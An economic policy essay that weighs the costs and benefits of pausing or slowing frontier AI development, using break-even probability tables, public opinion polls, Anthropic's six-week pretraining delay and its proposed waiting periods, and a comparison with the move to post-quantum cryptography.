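Nobody knows what a pause would cost, so the amounts in this table are only illustrations. People would lose $10,000 if a pause left their incomes $1,000 a year lower for ten years. They would lose $100,000 if it left their incomes $10,000 a year lower, which is conceivable if AI is about to make the economy grow much faster. The catastrophe kills everyone, so L is $10 million per person. The percentages are break-even probabilities, or how likely a catastrophe has to be for the pause to be worth its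 cost:

| Cost of the pause per person | Pause removes half the risk | Pause removes a tenth | Pause removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |
| $10,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| $100,000 | 2% | 10% | 100% |

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% should favour the pause in six of these nine cases and oppose it in the other three. If a pause is a tenth as effective, catastrophe must be ten times as likely to justify it.

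The table counts only people alive today. Giving weight to future generations would make L larger and every percentage smaller. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on such reasoning, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They think standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

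Jones similarly concludes that a 1% risk from AI, spread over the next two decades, could justify spending 5% of national output a year to reduce it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% a year was worthwhile even without counting the benefits to future generations.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, removing that risk completely would have been worth $30,000 per person. Since 4% of output is less than $4,000 per person, the sacrifice was worthwhile if it removed about an eighth of the risk.

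These calculations are about spending to reduce the risk, which need not slow AI down. The main cost of a pause is delayed or lost economic growth. Jones weighs this cost in an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, to work out when it is better to continue with AI and when to stop.

A simple example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, and each year of progress carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Stopping ends both the growth and the risk, but people keep what they have gained. A year of life at today's incomes is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. The best plan is the one with the highest average well-being at the end, counting extinction as zero:

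| How income affects well-being | Best time to stop | Income by then | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling adds the same amount | After 40 years | 55 times higher | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times higher | 4% |

Two people who agree about the danger and the growth can therefore differ by 35 years on when to stop, because they disagree about how much good it does to become very rich. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, both should refuse to start, because the break-even risk is 10% divided by six, or about 1.7% a year.

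### When inaction is the right response

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 should reject all nine pauses in the first table. They may also think that the warnings do harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites press coverage of an expert who called doomsday warnings a distraction from dangers that AI already poses. If the expert is right, a campaign for a pause has the further drawback of using up political effort that could have gone towards those dangers.

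Others accept that the danger is serious but think a pause would not reduce it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei (2026) gives three reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. Amodei does favour slowing down, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

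The first reason alone could rule out a pause. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, a catastrophe may become more likely. In that case e is negative, and a pause would be a mistake even if it cost nothing and the danger were certain.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also takes competition with China seriously but wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China would allow. The group therefore wants the United States to pause to gain time and show China that it is serious, then negotiate a slowdown by both countries. If the talks failed, the group would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. The group's disagreement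 with Amodei is largely about e, which depends on how China would respond and how long it would take to learn to build advanced AI safely.

The benefits lost through delay could also be very large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

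Such losses can be roughly valued in the same units as the catastrophe. About 0.9% of Americans die each year. If advanced AI would halve that rate, each year of delay exposes the average person to an extra 0.45% chance of dying, a loss worth $45,000 at $10 million per life. Counting only this loss, a one-year pause that removes a tenth of the risk of catastrophe breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 4.5%.

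This is probably an overestimate. Most people who die in a given year are old, so a cure would give them fewer extra years than the average person would lose in a catastrophe. Medical researchers could also keep using existing AI systems during a pause on more powerful ones. But the calculation shows that someone can value lives highly, take the danger seriously and still oppose a pause.

Regulation may require giving up much less than a pause would. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) questions the belief that safety oversight slows AI development so much that countries must abandon oversight to stay competitive. It also calls the idea of a Chinese AI "wild west" largely a myth. If Chinese developers face rules too, American developers have less to lose by accepting regulation.

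### Polls with and without a stated cost

In polls that mention no cost, large majorities say they are worried about the pace of AI. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 US adults in July and August 2025. Respondents read that some experts had proposed pausing work on AI that does better than people at most tasks until regulation was stronger. 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure.

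Public concern was still high a year later. In September 2026, 64% of 2,140 US adults said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The 64% would not necessarily support a pause, since someone can think a technology is moving too fast without wanting the government to stop it.

The polling firm Change Research did state a cost in its questions. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules for AI, even if this could mean losing the US lead to China. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive. Swartz doesn't give the exact percentages, so we can't tell how much mentioning the cost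 reduced support.

Many respondents may also have thought they had little to lose from stricter rules. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12% thought the United States was. Someone who thinks China is already ahead wouldn't see supporting stricter rules as giving up a US lead. The survey also found that 22% considered it not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead, while 43% considered it extremely or very important.

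The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closer to testing how much objections matter. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels in June 2026. Most questions asked them to choose between two approaches, each presented with its strongest objection. One option was mandatory standards, including safeguards to stop AI from helping to create biological weapons or evading human control. Another was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

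| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the temporary ban was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative. Verasight's 67% may therefore include many people who want some kind of safeguard and would stop supporting a pause if a milder safeguard were available. Similarly, 57% wanted a ban on local data centres when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards.

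Hearing an objection seems to have made little difference to support for safety reviews. When the institute asked people to choose between a formal review, like the one for new drugs, and a lighter approach, 68% chose the review. When it asked whether they supported or opposed a formal review before release, 65% supported it. The gap is within the margin of error, and the comparison with drugs may have raised the first figure. A voter who hears the objection that rules could slow innovation also doesn't learn by how much, or what that would mean for their own income.

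Asking people to rate goals one at a time shows even less about what they would sacrifice. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was a very or extremely important aim for the government, while about half said the same of promoting innovation. People can call every goal important, so these answers don't show which one they would give up. Change Research's 2025 survey found majorities for both stricter rules and keeping America's lead.

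Choice experiments can do better because they vary several features of a policy at once and measure how much each one matters, but they need to include the policy's economic cost as one of those features. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people choose between proposals that differ in whether they aim to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or companies are responsible, and whether the rules are national or international. These choices can show which aim people prefer, but not how much growth they would give up for safety.

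### Would people pay for it?

Nobody in these polls had to give anything up for the policy they supported. People often take fewer precautions than they say they will, as in the studies of health warnings. Some support for a pause could disappear once the pause affected people's jobs, savings or access to better AI.

However, people can sincerely support a law even if they wouldn't voluntarily make the sacrifice it requires. Someone might keep using AI tools because giving them up alone would achieve nothing, but still want a law that makes everyone give them up. The law removes the reason for free-riding. A useful question about willingness to pay would therefore describe a cost that everyone has to bear.

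Jones's estimates suggest that reducing AI risk might cost nearly $1,000 per American a year, if the country spent 1% of national output on it. A pollster could randomly assign people to be told that a policy would cost each person $100, $1,000 or $10,000 a year, then ask whether they supported it. The pollster could also ask how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how much the policy would reduce the risk.

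Those extra questions would separate several explanations for weak support. If people's estimates of the danger fell as the price rose, that would suggest solution aversion. If their estimates stayed the same and support hardly changed between $100 and $10,000, they would be adjusting too little for the cost. People who thought the policy wouldn't work could reasonably oppose it at any price.

### Six weeks' delay at Anthropic

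In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, until January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment (getting it to behave as its developers intend) and the security guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei said the delay was not a response to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

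Anthropic has not given a monetary figure for the delay. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. This makes the total sacrifice larger than the delay alone.

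The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic continues its other research during the delay, so much of the progress toward more capable models continues.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research into improving the capabilities of later ones. Amodei proposes that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median estimates of how much such waits would delay two milestones if they continued throughout the period of rapid progress:

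| Wait after each new model | AI can fully automate AI research | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently support Lifland's. They also quote Amodei's view that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and conclude that the proposed waits would not delay superintelligence that long.

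Critics such as Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, see the 14-day wait as far too small a response. Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop instead of slowing down. Häggström now assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Anthropic's models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous systems, so the 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks in total.

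But the six-week delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment, so the number of days gained is a poor measure of what it achieved. If the extra time made the next model much harder to steal, the delay could have been worthwhile even if it had no effect on when dangerous capabilities arrived. Nobody has estimated how much it reduced the risk of theft or misalignment.

Whether Anthropic did too little also depends on whose interests count. If it delayed, Anthropic would bear most of the loss from falling behind its competitors, while everyone would share the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe. A company that considered only its own interests would therefore delay less than is best for society.

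In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that this would work only if it were international and could make things worse if done badly.

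The employees were asking for the means to slow down, which would take much less sacrifice than a slowdown. Preparing for a pause can make sense even when the chance of danger is too low to justify starting one. But employees give up little by signing a statement, so the number of signatures doesn't show how much they would be willing to give up.

### A faster response on encryption

Companies responded very differently to a warning about encryption a few days after Amodei's announcement. On 2 December 2026, the US government urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the request in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

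Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Anthropic (2026), the two companies are bringing forward the date for moving their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and will finish critical systems sooner. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

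This doesn't show that companies act faster when the remedy is cheap. Neither company said how much the move would cost, and replacing the encryption in all of a large company's systems may not be cheaper than delaying one training run by six weeks.

The two cases also differ in other ways that affect the decision. Anthropic and OpenAI had found the cryptographic weaknesses themselves, so they had little reason to doubt the warning, whereas experts disagree about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. A remedy for the weaknesses was also ready, because the US standards agency had already published post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

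A company that changes its encryption protects its own systems even if its competitors do nothing, whereas one that pauses AI development alone falls behind them and may not make anyone safer. Anthropic and OpenAI were already planning to change their encryption, so heeding the warning only meant doing the work sooner. The government had also asked organisations to hurry, which gave companies another reason to act.

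Any of these differences could explain the faster response, so the comparison can't show how much the cost mattered. The encryption move is also still only a promise, while the pretraining delay has already begun. A better test would compare companies that receive the same cryptographic warning but have different amounts of old encryption to replace. If those with more to replace moved more slowly, cost would be a likely reason, although such companies might also be older or have fewer security staff.

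### Which mistake to expect

Suppose a pause costs $10,000 per person and removes a tenth of the risk, and is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. Someone who makes only 26% of the adjustment that the costs require, as students did when setting a fault detector, would not support a pause until they thought the chance was 23%. If they thought it was 5%, they would oppose a pause that they should support.

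If the pause costs $80,000 and removes only a hundredth of the risk, it is worth its cost only when the chance of catastrophe is above 80%. The same person would support it at anything above 59%, so if they put the chance at 70%, they would favour a pause that costs more than it is worth. This mistake is probably much rarer, because few people think a catastrophe is that likely.

The polls neither confirm nor rule out these predictions. Majority support for a pause doesn't look like an under-response, but people can't take a policy's cost into account if they don't know it. Voters judging a danger that has never occurred are also in a very different situation from students who lost points for misclassifying products.

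An expensive remedy can have a low break-even probability if the possible loss is large enough. A pause that costs $100,000 per person and halves the risk is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%. Partial adjustment would lead people to wait for a 27% chance, so they would respond too weakly. If the remedy is both expensive and ineffective, partial adjustment predicts too much support for it. Weak support in that case would need another explanation, such as free-riding, solution aversion or a loss of trust after earlier warnings that seemed false, or it might be the right response.
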